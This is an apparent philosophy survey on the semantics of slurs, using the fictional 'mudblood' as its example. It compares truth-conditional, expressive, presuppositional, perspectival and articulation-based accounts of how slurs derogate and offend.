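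Hom also argues that a theory of meaning doesn't have to explain every reaction to a word. This is reasonable for offence, but it doesn't help with derogation. Suppose two bigots are alone, and one asks, "Is the new teacher a mudblood?" The speaker hasn't predicated the property of anyone, and nobody is there to take offence, so on Hom and May's account there is neither derogation nor offence. Yet the question seems to demean muggle-borns. Hom and May can say it reveals a vile belief, but this won't satisfy people who think the speaker has derogated muggle-borns.

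Hom uses the same distinction to explain reclamation. When Hermione tells a friend, "We mudbloods should stick together," the word keeps its meaning, and she literally derogates them both. But her friend can see that she isn't sincerely condemning herself, so he or she looks for another purpose and recognises a protest. Draco can't use the word to protest in this way, because listeners have a more obvious explanation for his words. Hom adds that some Latino speakers can reportedly use a reclaimed slur among Black Americans, presumably because both groups face similar bigotry. If so, who can reclaim a slur depends partly on what listeners can plausibly infer about the speaker, and not only on who belongs to the target group.

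### What replacing the slur changes

On Hom and May's account, replacing "mudblood" with "muggle-born" changes the proposition a sentence expresses, and often whether the sentence is true. Suppose again that fifty muggle-borns have enrolled at the school.

| Original sentence | True? | After the replacement | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione is a mudblood. | No | Hermione is muggle-born. | Yes |
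| Hermione is not a mudblood. | Yes | Hermione is not muggle-born. | No |
| No mudbloods enrolled this year. | Yes | No muggle-borns enrolled this year. | No |
| Draco thinks Hermione is a mudblood. | Yes | Draco thinks Hermione is muggle-born. | Yes, but this is a different belief |

In the first row, the replacement keeps part of the original claim, because anyone who deserves condemnation for being muggle-born is muggle-born. Dropping the rest makes a false claim true. In the second row, the replacement makes a true claim false.

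Some sentences stop making sense when a neutral term replaces the slur. In an example adapted from Hom, "Schools that treat muggle-borns as mudbloods are bigoted" is a sensible complaint, but "Schools that treat muggle-borns as muggle-borns are bigoted" is not.

A faithful rewrite would have to keep the whole claim, as in "Hermione ought to be condemned for being muggle-born". That sentence contains no slur and might upset fewer people, but on this view it derogates Hermione just as much. Derogation therefore can't be separated from meaning, though some of the offence may be removable.

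Inferentialists reach a similar conclusion. Under Dummett's rules, a speaker can apply "mudblood" and "muggle-born" on the same evidence, but only "mudblood" permits the conclusion that Hermione is inferior. Replacing "mudblood" with "muggle-born" therefore keeps the grounds for the statement and removes that consequence. Some slurs have no such replacement. Mühlebach, following Lauren Ashwell, points to a slur for women who supposedly have too many sexual partners. "Too many" is already a judgement, and everyday English has no neutral word for the same women.

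Mühlebach also argues that critics of a slur must challenge the practices around it as well as the word. If wizards kept treating muggle-borns as inferior, they could come to draw the same conclusion from "muggle-born", and the replacement would gradually become derogatory too.

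## The view that derogation is a second layer of meaning

Many philosophers and linguists think that a speaker who says "Hermione is a mudblood" conveys both the proposition that Hermione is muggle-born and contempt for muggle-borns. On this view, the contempt is part of the word's meaning but not of the proposition, so "Hermione is not a mudblood" denies that she is muggle-born but still conveys the contempt. This is roughly the pattern that was a serious problem for Hom and May.

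### Frege's tone and Kaplan's "ouch"

The idea goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. As Hedger explains in *Meaning and Racial Slurs*, Frege held that replacing "horse" with "steed" doesn't change the thought a sentence expresses, even though "steed" sounds grander. He treated "alas", "thank God" and the contrast that "but" adds to "and" the same way. Philosophers call this extra element tone. Frege mostly set it aside as irrelevant to science, so the term labels the second layer but does little to explain it.

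David Kaplan gave the second layer its own rules, which cover when an expression is used correctly rather than when it is true. A speaker uses "ouch" correctly, roughly, when they are in pain. "I am in pain" is true in just those circumstances. But if someone says "ouch" when nothing hurts, they have displayed a pain they don't have, and nobody could sensibly reply "That's false," as they could if the speaker had said "I am in pain."

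Some sentences both describe something and display the speaker's attitude. We can infer "Kaplan was promoted" from "That damn Kaplan was promoted", but the reverse inference seems wrong because it adds an attitude that the premise doesn't express. Kaplan calls a sentence "true-plus" when its description is accurate and the speaker has the attitude it displays. Hedger (2012), in *The Semantics of Racial Slurs*, objects that "Hermione is a mudblood" would then be true-plus when a sincere bigot says it. Hedger proposes instead that slurs only display contempt, much as "sir" only displays respect, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

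Kaplan's result seems less bad than Hedger suggests. "True-plus" only means that the contempt is real, not that anyone deserves it, and Draco's contempt is real. Hedger's alternative also has a problem. A waiter who says "Your dinner is ready, sir" to a woman makes a mistake without saying anything false, but the rest of the sentence still means that her dinner is ready. In "Hermione is a mudblood", the slur is the whole predicate, so if it describes nothing, it is hard to see how a listener could learn from the sentence that Hermione's parents aren't wizards.

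### Potts's two dimensions

The linguist Christopher Potts turned Kaplan's distinction into a formal system. Potts, in *The expressive dimension*, argues that words such as "damn" and "bastard" act directly on the context of a conversation, and that speakers struggle to say what these words mean. For "That damn dog is barking", the analysis runs roughly as follows:

1. "That dog" picks out a particular dog, say Rex.
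2. "Is barking" applies to Rex and yields the proposition that Rex is barking.
3. "Damn" also applies to Rex, but it yields a change in the conversation's record of the speaker's attitudes.

"Not" turns a proposition into its denial. It can act on the result of step 2, but step 3 produces no proposition for it to deny. In *I like that damn paper*, Zimmermann describes the general rule that expressive meaning can depend on descriptive meaning, but no descriptive word takes expressive meaning as an input.

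Potts represents each attitude with an expressive index, which lists the person who has the attitude, an interval between −1 and 1, and the target. Intervals below zero stand for negative attitudes and those above zero for positive ones, and a narrower interval means a more intense attitude. Suppose Anna is talking about Rex and has not yet revealed how she feels about him. The index is ⟨Anna, [−1, 1], Rex⟩, which leaves every attitude open. The figures below are invented for illustration.

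| What Anna says | What happens to the proposition that Rex is barking | Anna's attitude to Rex |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is barking. | She asserts it. | [−1, 1] |
| That damn dog is barking. | She asserts it. | [−0.9, −0.2] |
| That damn dog isn't barking. | She denies it. | [−0.9, −0.2] |
| Is that damn dog barking? | She leaves it open. | [−0.9, −0.2] |

If Anna swears at Rex again, the interval might narrow to [−0.9, −0.6]. Potts requires each new interval to lie inside the old one, so the next one can't be [0.3, 0.8]. This would explain why it is jarring to say "That damn dog is barking again! I'm so pleased with him." Taken literally, the rule would also prevent Anna from ever coming to like Rex, so the interval presumably has to reset at some point.

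Zimmermann thinks that the target of the expressed attitude can be a property as well as an individual. Someone can say "Peter is a damn Republican, but I still like him as a person" without being inconsistent, because "damn" expresses dislike of the property of being a Republican, not of Peter. This change suits slurs, since a bigot can like Hermione and still despise muggle-borns.

Potts did not design the system for slurs, and he makes no claims about them in his slides for *Expressives and the limits of compositionality* (Potts, 2013). An earlier version of the theory assumed that no single word could both describe and express. Elin McCready removed that assumption, according to *Slurs and speech acts* (Frigerio and Tenchini, 2025). On McCready's analysis, "mudblood" contributes "is muggle-born" to the proposition and separately conveys that being muggle-born is bad. This second message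 is a conventional implicature, so the word's meaning commits the speaker to it, but it doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

The extended theory explains why slurs keep nearly all of their offence in questions and conditionals. It also suggests why negation weakened general insults more than slurs. Zimmermann observes that "bastard" behaves descriptively after "is", so a nursery worker can say that it's not true that little Kresge is a real bastard and mean it kindly. In a sentence with "Mudblood", by contrast, "not" can deny only group membership. But then a negated slur should keep all of its offence, so the theory, like Hom and May's, needs metalinguistic negation to explain the drop that Carrus and Panzeri found.

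Reported speech is also awkward for this view. The linguist Angelika Kratzer pointed out that if a woman says her father screamed about "that bastard Webster", the contempt may be entirely her father's. Potts's index specifies who holds the attitude, and in a report that person could be Draco rather than the speaker. That might explain why reporting a slur reduces its offence without removing it, since listeners often can't tell whose contempt it is.

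Frigerio and Tenchini raise a different objection, that "being muggle-born is bad" is still a claim someone could correct. People who hear a slur don't usually respond as if the speaker had made a factual error. Frigerio and Tenchini therefore think the speaker performs two speech acts, asserting something about Hermione and also expressing contempt, as "I'm sorry" expresses regret. A person who says "I'm sorry" without feeling regret has still expressed it, although insincerely.

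### Contempt as something taken for granted

Philippe Schlenker (2007) argues in *Expressive presuppositions* that a separate dimension of meaning is unnecessary. On his account, words such as "mudblood" trigger presuppositions about the speaker's state of mind, in this case that the speaker believes muggle-borns are despicable. Listeners sometimes question ordinary presuppositions, for example by saying "I didn't know John used to smoke," but this one is self-fulfilling, because using the word is normally enough to convince everyone that the speaker has the belief.

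It may be too easy to accept. A listener who hates bigotry can agree that Hermione is muggle-born and that Draco despises muggle-borns, since both are true. As Marques and García-Carpintero point out in *Really Expressive Presuppositions and How to Block Them*, following Williamson and Nunberg, this leaves the listener with no reason to object. Cepollaro considers a presupposition about the group instead: muggle-borns are despicable for being muggle-born. An unprejudiced listener can't accept that. (In *Building Evaluation into Language* (2016), Cepollaro extends the presuppositional account to thick terms.)

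Both versions face Stojnić and Lepore's objection that slurs still offend in conditionals and reports that normally filter or plug presuppositions. For reports, presuppositional theorists can reasonably reply that, as the linguist Lauri Karttunen warned, all plugs let some presuppositions through. Peter Lasersohn adds that speakers avoid repeating a highly charged word if listeners might attribute the attitude to them. The experiments support this reply, because slurs kept some of their offence when reported.

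Filtering is harder to defend. In Lasersohn's example, someone who considers John a saint adds that "if he ever screws me over, I'll crush the bastard". The speaker isn't yet calling John a bastard. But "bastard" is a general insult, and nobody has produced an equally convincing example with a slur.

Marques and García-Carpintero argue that people in a conversation keep track of shared emotional attitudes as well as shared beliefs, open questions and plans. "Mudblood" requires everyone to share contempt for muggle-borns and to treat it as fitting. A speaker can use an "if" clause to suppose that a proposition is true, but not to supply that contempt. They compare this with questions. "What we want is apple juice" is a natural answer when a waiter has asked what we want. "If someone asks what we want, what we want is apple juice" sounds odd, because supposing that someone asks a question is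 not the same as asking it.

This is a good explanation of why filtering fails, but it weakens the evidence that slurs carry presuppositions, since filtering is one of the main ways to recognise a presupposition. Marques and García-Carpintero accept that the argument about filtering is compatible with a conventional implicature, but they prefer the presuppositional account on other grounds. Cepollaro's *In defence of a presuppositional account of slurs* (2015) argues that philosophers have drawn too rigid a line between presupposition and conventional implicature.

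### Camp's perspectives

*Slurring Perspectives* (Camp, 2013) argues that slurs present information from a perspective that listeners find hard to dislodge, even when they want to resist it. A perspective is looser than the sentence or single attitude that the accounts so far use to state what a slur conveys. It is a way of thinking about a group that influences what a person notices about its members and how they explain it. Someone with Draco's perspective might see a muggle-born student's good marks as pushiness, without believing any general claim about muggle-borns.

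In *The Semantics of Slurs*, Camp describes the use of a slur as two coordinated speech acts. A speaker who calls Hermione a mudblood says that she belongs to the group and also commits to the derogating perspective as appropriate. The perspective need not involve contempt. Camp thinks some bigots feel fear or disgust instead, and that a speaker can even sound pleased, for example when saying that it's good to have so many mudbloods at the school because they bring the best food.

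Camp expects the commitment to survive negation, questions and conditionals. A speaker who reports what someone else says or thinks can sometimes avoid the commitment, as in "Draco thinks the mudbloods will take over the school. I think it's wonderful that so many muggle-borns are joining us." But Camp finds this works less often than with ordinary presuppositions.

Stojnić and Lepore doubt that even a perspective is broad enough to cover everything a slur brings to mind. A slur can remind listeners of who coined it or who held power over whom, which goes well beyond a way of thinking about muggle-borns. If Camp included all these associations in the word's meaning, two people with different associations would disagree about what the word means, when they seem to disagree only about how bad it is. *Slurs Are Directives* makes a related proposal, that the speaker tells listeners to adopt the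 perspective. This makes it clearer why listeners feel a need to refuse.

### Identity Expressivism

Jeshion's theory, Identity Expressivism, returns to contempt but gives it a more precise object. According to Jeshion, a slur has three components when someone uses it as a weapon:

- The group-designating component refers to the same people as the neutral counterpart, so "mudblood" refers to muggle-borns.
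- The expressive component expresses contempt for muggle-borns because they are muggle-born.
- The identifying component presents being muggle-born as what fundamentally defines Hermione as a person.

Only the group-designating component affects whether a sentence is true. "Hermione is a mudblood" is therefore true whenever "Hermione is muggle-born" is, and it means the same as "Hermione is a goddamn muggle-born", or "Hermione is muggle-born" said in a contemptuous tone. Draco expresses contempt without asserting that muggle-borns deserve it. By expressing it, he treats Hermione as a lesser person, and Jeshion thinks this treatment is the derogation.

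The table compares the accounts. Questions and plain negation shouldn't block the second layer on any of them, and quotation marks should.

| Account | What the speaker conveys about muggle-borns | How | Other settings that should block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts, as extended to slurs | A negative attitude | A separate expressive dimension | None, though a report may shift the attitude to someone else |
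| Schlenker | The speaker believes they are despicable | A self-fulfilling presupposition | Reports, and conditionals that state the belief |
| Cepollaro | They are despicable for being muggle-born | A presupposition about the group | Reports, and conditionals that state the claim |
| Camp | A derogating way of thinking about them is appropriate | A second speech act | Some reports |
| Jeshion | Contempt, and the idea that being muggle-born defines them | Expressive meaning | Any use in which the word is not a weapon |

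Jeshion's three components apply only when a speaker uses the slur as a weapon, so her theory doesn't predict that a careful report will derogate anyone. She attributes any remaining offence to other causes, though it is disputed whether one theory should combine several mechanisms.

### The Specificity Problem

Stojnić and Lepore think all of these accounts fail for the same reason. Each one has to name some specific belief, attitude or perspective that a slur conveys, and they argue that a speaker can always use the slur and deny having it. Their argument has three steps:

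1. A speaker can't coherently deny something that is part of a word's conventional meaning.
2. Whatever attitude we choose, a speaker can call Hermione a mudblood and coherently deny having that attitude.
3. Therefore, no such attitude is part of the conventional meaning of "mudblood".

The evidence for step 2 is sentences such as "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods! They are my favorite wizards!" Stojnić and Lepore find this offensive but coherent. They contrast it with a speaker who angrily says that the goddamned dog is barking again and then cheerfully adds that they are pleased with the dog. If "mudblood" expressed contempt the way "goddamned" expresses annoyance, the two speeches should sound equally odd. Stojnić and Lepore also describe bigots who use slurs in casual conversation without feeling anything in particular at the time.

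A speaker who says "I love mudbloods" doesn't withdraw the insult. This is a problem for anyone who defends the view by saying that speakers only suggest contempt, since speakers can coherently withdraw a suggestion. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that the insult comes from the word's sound and spelling, not from its content.

Differences in strength create another difficulty. Potts's intervals could represent a mild slur as [−0.5, −0.2] and a vicious one as [−0.9, −0.7], but this would again turn disagreements about which slur is worse into disagreements about meaning.

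### Jeshion's reply

Jeshion agrees that the argument works against Schlenker. "Hermione is a mudblood, but I don't believe that muggle-borns are despicable" is coherent, because a person can have contempt for a group without believing anything so definite about it. Contempt is an emotional stance of looking down on others as lesser. A snob can look down on people while sincerely believing that everyone is equal.

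Jeshion then separates three claims that the Specificity Problem might make about competent speakers:

- They need not be feeling contempt at the moment they use the slur.
- They need not have any lasting feelings of contempt.
- They may have no contempt at all.

Identity Expressivism is compatible with the claims about feelings. Drawing on psychological research, Jeshion argues that contempt is a standing way of regarding people and, unlike fear or anger, has no characteristic feeling. It can show as hatred, disgust, mockery, pity or indifference, or not show at all. It can coexist with appreciation, so someone who despises a politician can still say that the goddamn man is well organised. People can also have contempt without realising it. The casual bigots and the speaker who praises muggle-borns' cooking may therefore be expressing contempt.

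Only the claim that speakers may have no contempt at all contradicts the theory, and Jeshion disputes the evidence for it. If "I love mudbloods" means that the speaker doesn't regard muggle-borns as lesser in any way, Jeshion finds it just as deviant as "Hermione is a goddamn muggle-born. I love muggle-borns!" The test has to assume that the speaker fully understands the slur and is using it as a weapon, and we would then want to know why anyone would attack a group they love.

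Jeshion explains why the denial might still seem acceptable by comparing it with what the philosopher Jennifer Saul calls a figleaf. A politician who uses "inner city" to hint at race might add the figleaf "Anyway, I love Black people!" This is coherent because "inner city" also has an innocent meaning. A slur used as a weapon has no innocent meaning, but people are so used to hearing figleaves that they may not notice when one doesn't make sense.

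Jeshion is right to distinguish contempt from belief, and the distinction answers much of the objection. But if contempt can look like pity or indifference, coexist with admiration and go unnoticed by the person who has it, then hardly anything a speaker says or does could show that they lack it. This makes the theory harder to refute, partly because it predicts less about how speakers will behave.

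The argument also relies heavily on the assumption that the speaker is using the slur as a weapon. Suppose Draco trips Hermione in a corridor and announces that he loves muggle-borns. That is odd too, but only because he tripped her, and tripping someone has no linguistic meaning. The oddness of "I love mudbloods" might similarly come from the attack and not from the word. Without the assumption, Stojnić and Lepore's judgement is easier to share. An elderly wizard who grew up with the word might say the sentence with real affection. Jeshion could reply that the wizard doesn't fully understand the word or is blind to his own contempt, but this would need evidence beyond his use of the word.

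Insincere uses of slurs raise a related problem. Marques and García-Carpintero report that Jeshion has elsewhere accepted that competent speakers sometimes use slurs without contempt, and that listeners are still right to treat them as having expressed it. They object that speakers who have no contempt cannot express their own contempt, in Jeshion's sense. Frigerio and Tenchini's comparison with "I'm sorry" suggests a reply, which is that a slur's conventional function is to express contempt whether or not the speaker has any. This version of the theory seems better, but it still predicts that openly denying the contempt will sound odd, as "I'm sorry, and I don't regret it at all" does.

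Much depends on whether the denial sounds odd, and specialists disagree about that. Hedger even finds it odd to answer "Is Hermione a mudblood?" with "Yes, but muggle-borns are not contemptible", which is close to the kind of denial that Jeshion accepts, as do Stojnić and Lepore. The experiments by Carrus and Panzeri and by Cepollaro and colleagues didn't test sentences of this kind. A useful study would ask ordinary speakers to compare pairs like "mudblood" and "goddamn muggle-born", but with real slurs and identical denials. For now, the Specificity Problem is a serious objection to theories on which a slur conveys a belief, but it doesn't refute Identity Expressivism.

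### What disappears with the insult

If derogation is a second layer of meaning, replacing "mudblood" with "muggle-born" usually doesn't change the proposition. "No mudbloods enrolled this year" and "No muggle-borns enrolled this year" are true in the same circumstances, whereas on Hom and May's account one can be true while the other is false. The presupposition that Cepollaro considers may be an exception. Many philosophers think that a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. If "mudblood" presupposes that muggle-borns are despicable, which is false, the replacement could turn a sentence with no truth value into a true one.

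The replacement also discards information about the speaker. Suppose a teacher is investigating whether Draco bullies muggle-borns, and someone has changed every "mudblood" in his letters to "muggle-born". The teacher can still learn whom Draco wrote about and what he said they did. But in Potts's terms, the interval for Draco's attitude has widened from something like [−0.9, −0.5] back to [−1, 1], and the teacher has lost the most important evidence.

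An editor could restore some of this by writing "Draco, who was contemptuous of muggle-borns, wrote that Hermione was muggle-born." This describes his contempt without displaying it, just as "I am in pain" describes what "ouch" displays, so it informs the teacher without derogating Hermione. On Jeshion's account, a short description of the contempt might be enough, provided it also mentions that Draco treats being muggle-born as what defines Hermione. Any description would leave something out on Camp's account, because perspectives are open-ended.

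Removing the slur doesn't always remove the insult. On Jeshion's account, Draco can express the same contempt by saying "muggle-born" with a sneer or by writing "goddamn muggle-born", and an editor who looked only for slurs would miss both.

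## The view that the offence lies outside meaning

Several philosophers think that "mudblood" means the same as "muggle-born", so no part of its meaning is insulting. They attribute the offence to something else about the slur, such as who usually says it, the rules against saying it, its history, or even how it sounds or looks.

### Talking like the people who use the word

Nunberg starts with the people who use a slur. Draco and his friends say "mudblood", while most wizards say "muggle-born". When a speaker chooses "mudblood" over the usual word, listeners infer that the speaker sides with Draco's circle and shares its attitudes.

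Nunberg compares using a slur to a university dean's remark that junior scholars who neglect research "ain't gonna get tenure". "Ain't" means the same as "isn't", but deans normally say "isn't". By talking like someone without a degree, the dean implied that nobody needs a degree to see the point. Nunberg calls this a ventriloquistic implicature, because the speaker suggests something by borrowing another group's voice. Dictionaries label "ain't" as nonstandard and slurs as offensive, and Nunberg thinks both labels describe facts about the words that aren't part of their meaning.

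Suggestions of this kind are hard to withdraw. If someone says "Alas, the Warriors lost" and adds that they are deeply despondent, they sound even more ironic. Listeners also tend to attribute these suggestions to whoever is speaking, even when the speaker is reporting someone else's words. Suppose a boss complains about Bill's "billet-doux" (a love letter, but here a sarcastic word for an angry email). An employee who repeats the word when reporting the complaint sounds sarcastic too, because the employee could have said "email". This would help explain why a reported slur keeps some of its offence.

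Nunberg's account also explains how speakers who mean well can offend. In the 1950s and 1960s, white hipsters used what they considered an affectionate word for Black people, many of whom found it condescending. The two sides disagreed about whether the hipsters' picture of Black life was accurate or demeaning, and it would be odd to say that either had the word's definition wrong.

The comparison with "ain't" is weak, though, because the word suggests nothing special among people who always say it, whereas Draco still derogates muggle-borns when he says "mudblood" to his friends, even though he isn't imitating how another group talks. Nunberg could answer that Draco's friends also know the polite word, and avoid it to show one another that they belong together. That is plausible for Draco, but it doesn't explain why a slur can insult someone when it slips out by accident, or upset students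 when a teacher quotes it.

Diaz-Legaspe, Liu and Stainton (2019) give the dictionary's label a larger role. English speakers know that "residence" suits a formal letter and "tummy" suits a conversation with a small child. Linguists say such words belong to different registers, or varieties of language. On this account, "mudblood" differs from "muggle-born" because it belongs to a derogatory and impolite register, and knowing this is part of knowing the word. Jeshion counts the account as a theory of content because it relies on conventional rules for using words, which puts it on the border between the two camps. The account describes what a learner has to know about a slur, but labelling a word "derogatory" doesn't explain how it derogates.

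### Forbidden words and words with a history

In 2013, Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed that the only thing all slurs have in common is that people prohibit them. A speaker who says one breaks the prohibition, which offends anyone who cares about it. This explains why a slur can still offend inside quotation marks, since a rule against saying a word can also cover quoting it.

Lepore has since rejected the proposal. *Inflammatory Language* points out that Jewish tradition forbids people to pronounce the name of God, but nobody thinks the name is a slur. In the nineteenth century, the Russian Empire banned Ukrainian, Polish, Lithuanian and Belarusian, and their words did not become slurs. The proposal also seems to get the explanation backwards, since people presumably prohibit slurs because they are offensive.

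Stone (2025), in *Articulations and associations*, still thinks that prohibition could add to a slur's offence, even if it isn't the original source. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian authorities insisted on the phrase "special military operation", so calling the invasion a "war" became a way to show opposition. People can send a message by breaking a rule about words, whatever the reason for the rule. Similarly, someone who says "mudblood" when everyone knows it is forbidden shows contempt for the rule as well as for muggle-borns.

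In 2018, Lepore and Stone had argued instead that a slur calls up images and ideas it has picked up over its history, and that these vary too much from person to person to count as its meaning. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) also relies on history. Typically, outsiders gave the group its name while oppressing or dominating it, and people who approve of the oppression have gone on using the name. Members of the group take offence because they recognise that the word has this history. How much the word hurts depends largely on whether the oppression continues and how many people would like to restore it.

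Antony thinks this explains how people can use slurs innocently. A neighbour in North Carolina once told Antony and her husband about beating down a price, using a verb formed from the name of her husband's ethnic group. His expression changed as he spoke, and he apologised, saying it was "just what we called it". Antony believed him, and concludes that a speaker can pick up a slur without learning that it expresses contempt. Jeshion's theory, which is limited to speakers who understand the slur, doesn't cover this case.

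A word's standing can also change within a few years even though it refers to the same people. Antony cites a 1968 poll in which more than two-thirds of Black Americans preferred an older name for their group, but by 1974 most preferred "Black". Activists had argued that the older name implied inferiority, and newspapers and courts gradually dropped it.

### The Articulation Account

Stojnić and Lepore go further and argue that the offence comes from a word's articulations, the forms in which people say, write or sign it, and not from the word itself. For example, "color" and "colour" are two written articulations of one word. On the Articulation Account, "mudblood" offends because its usual sound and spelling automatically set off negative associations. These associations come from history, culture and individual psychology, so they differ between people and change over time.

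Stojnić and Lepore first have to show that the offence doesn't come from meaning. They combine the Specificity Problem with the observation that nothing a speaker adds seems to make a slur harmless:

1. If a slur's conventional meaning included some insulting content, a speaker couldn't coherently use the slur and deny that content.
2. If speakers only suggested the content, they could remove the offence by denying it.
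3. Whatever content we choose, a speaker can use the slur and coherently deny it.
4. The denial doesn't remove the offence.
5. Therefore, the offence comes neither from the slur's conventional meaning nor from anything the speaker suggests.

The conclusion follows from the steps, but each step can be challenged. Hom, who compares slurs to "water", would reject step 1. Someone who knows no chemistry could coherently deny that water contains hydrogen. In the same way, a bigot could deny that muggle-borns have some trait without realising that the trait is part of what "mudblood" means.

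Step 2 is too strong. Some suggestions are hard to withdraw, as Nunberg's example of "alas" shows. An effect can also persist after the speaker withdraws the content that caused it. If Draco calls Hermione stupid and immediately takes it back, she may still be hurt, even though the hurt came entirely from what he said.

Step 3 generalises from a few examples to every possible content, and Jeshion disputes the examples that matter most for contempt. Step 4 seems right about offence, but listeners might still be upset because the speaker broke a taboo or reminded them of a stereotype, and this wouldn't show that derogation is independent of meaning. The argument is strongest against theories that say speakers know the insulting content and that this content explains all of the offence.

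### Soundalikes and spellings

To show that the offence doesn't belong to the word either, Stojnić and Lepore describe cases in which someone produced the sound or spelling of a slur without using or quoting the slur. In 2020, a communications professor at the University of Southern California explained that languages have different filler words, such as "um" in English, and then pronounced a common Mandarin one that sounds like a slur for Black people. According to Stojnić and Lepore, the professor had said in advance which word was coming, so nobody was confused. Some students were still outraged and said it had caused them pain. The Mandarin word has no such effect when it is written.

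In 1999, a white aide to the mayor of Washington, DC, described a budget using an old word for "stingy". The word has no historical connection with the slur it resembles, but a Black colleague complained, and the word has had a bad reputation ever since. In Australia, Krispy Kreme apologised for an advertisement that replaced letters in "congratulations" with doughnuts and accidentally spelled a racial slur.

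In other cases, a single word offends in one form but not in another. The Chinese name "Yao", for an ethnic group, sounds the same however people write it, but an older character with a component for beasts is insulting, while one with a component for people is not.

Censored spellings seem to work the same way. *Inflammatory Language* compares "'You mudbl\*\*d,' Draco yelled" with "'You the M-word,' Draco yelled". Only the censored spelling fits into the sentence, because it is still a form of the word Draco used, while "the M-word" is a description of that word. If "mudbl\*\*d" offends less than the full spelling, the difference must come from the spelling, since the word and its meaning are the same.

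The Chinese example supports this view less than it seems to. It shows that a written form can be insulting when the spoken word isn't. But the component for beasts has a meaning of its own, and Stone notes that the character implicitly classifies the people it names as animals. The insult therefore seems to come from what part of the character means, not from associations its shape happens to have acquired.

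### Does the sound matter, or the word?

The Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2025) published Stojnić and Lepore's summary of their book alongside commentaries by Jeshion, Hom, Antony and Stone. The issue contains no reply to the commentaries, but in the summary Stojnić and Lepore anticipate one of the main objections, that sounds and spellings matter only because they help people recognise the slur.

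Antony defends this objection with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who lit his pipe on the way out of a New York subway station. A police officer objected that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he would have to let everyone do it. Morgenbesser replied, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" He was alluding to Immanuel Kant's view that people should act only on principles everyone could follow, but the officer heard an obscene insult and took him to the police station. The police released him only after a colleague came and explained Kant's ethics.

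Antony thinks the officer might have laughed if he had understood which word Morgenbesser was saying. If someone instead tried to say the insult but mispronounced it as "Kant", the officer would probably feel insulted once he realised what the speaker had meant. The sound is the same in both cases, but the officer's reaction depends on which word he thinks the speaker is trying to say. Antony adds that if someone told Hermione "Draco called you a you-know-what", she would probably be hurt without hearing the slur.

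Stojnić and Lepore compare a badly mispronounced slur to a punch that misses, where the target may blame the attacker but won't feel the pain. They also argue that people objected to the Mandarin filler word even though they knew it wasn't the slur. Antony replies that people can recognise words too quickly to notice, so we can't tell by introspection whether a sound upsets us directly.

A theory that relies on sound alone has trouble explaining reclamation. When Hermione says "We mudbloods should stick together," the word may sound exactly as it does when Draco says it, but her friend reacts differently because of what the friend knows about her. Stojnić and Lepore note that reclaimed slurs sometimes have their own pronunciation or spelling, which could carry milder associations. But they add that outsiders offend people with either version, so the form can't explain the whole difference.

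Hom supports the objection with two kinds of example. Racists have used "Monday" as code for a slur it doesn't resemble, and "chin" and "sink" offend nobody although they resemble a slur for Chinese people. The table lists these examples.

| Example | Is it the slur? | Does it look or sound like the slur? | Does it offend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mandarin filler word, spoken | No | Yes | Yes, some listeners |
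| The Mandarin filler word, written | No | No | No |
| "Chin" | No | Partly | No |
| "Monday", used as code | No | No | Yes, if listeners know the code |
| "Mudbl\*\*d" | Yes | Partly | Less than the full spelling |
| "Draco called you a you-know-what" | No | No | Probably, according to Antony |

Resemblance to a slur is neither necessary nor sufficient for offence. Stojnić and Lepore could say that "Monday" has acquired its own associations, but it acquired them by standing in for the slur, which suggests that they came from the slur as a word rather than from the slur's sound. The Mandarin case is harder for Antony to explain, unless the students briefly heard the slur despite the warning.

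People may also misjudge whether a word's sound is what bothers them. Stone describes research by Paul Thibodeau on why so many people dislike the word "moist". They tend to blame its sound, but Thibodeau found that its association with disgusting bodily functions better explained their dislike.

Stone also mentions a Japanese suffix, "yagaru", which expresses contempt for whoever performs an action. Speakers can attach it to a verb to produce a form a listener has never encountered. That form can't have associations yet, so the contempt seems to belong to the suffix itself. "Yagaru" isn't a slur, because it doesn't target a group, but a slur that worked the same way would be strong evidence against the Articulation Account.

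Stojnić and Lepore can reply that associations between forms can mimic associations between meanings. The program word2vec represents each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. These lists reflect some facts, such as which city is the capital of which country, and some stereotypes, such as sewing being feminine and carpentry masculine. Stone answers with a 2017 study in which such lists captured only a few kinds of relationship well. Today's language models learn far more from text, so the reply is stronger than that study suggests. But the more closely a form's associations track meaning, the harder it is to explain why they belong to the form instead of the word.

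### Several causes of offence

Jeshion thinks that Stojnić and Lepore are wrong to look for a single cause of offence. On a multiple-mechanism theory, a speaker can derogate someone through the meaning of a slur, while listeners can also take offence because the slur brings a stereotype to mind, adds to the effects of a long history of oppression, or breaks a taboo.

This weakens several of Stojnić and Lepore's arguments. They object, for example, that Potts's theory can't explain why slurs for the same group differ so much in strength. But Potts could say that the slurs express similar attitudes and that their different histories explain why one hurts more than another. To rule this out, Stojnić and Lepore would need to show that a theory of meaning can't include any other source of offence.

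Jeshion also doubts that soundalikes deserve so much attention. She argues that they very rarely cause outrage unless they resemble one particular slur for Black people. Actions that look like offensive ones will sometimes offend too, and this doesn't require a new theory. The doughnut advertisement shows that soundalikes of other slurs can also offend, though a few incidents aren't evidence that this is common. If sound were the main source of offence, we might expect many more complaints about words that happen to resemble slurs.

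A theory with several mechanisms could explain almost anything if its defenders could add another for each difficult case. Jeshion agrees that they shouldn't add mechanisms "willy-nilly", but doesn't give rules for when they may. Still, there are independent reasons to believe in the mechanisms she uses. Swear words show that breaking a taboo can offend people without derogating a group, and Fasoli and colleagues found that slurs changed the words people associated with gay men. A combination of causes therefore seems more likely than any single one, but whether meaning is one of them remains open.

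### Derogation without offence

The Articulation Account has the most difficulty explaining derogation. In Jeshion's thought experiment, one of two prejudiced friends uses their slur for a man who doesn't know the word. The sound can't upset him, but the speaker has still derogated him.

Stojnić and Lepore could point out that the speaker and the friend have associations with the word. But as Hom observes, bigots are often comfortable with a slur's associations, so these needn't be negative for them. The comparison with a missed punch doesn't help either, because someone who throws a punch is trying to hit their target, while this speaker knows that the man won't understand the word.

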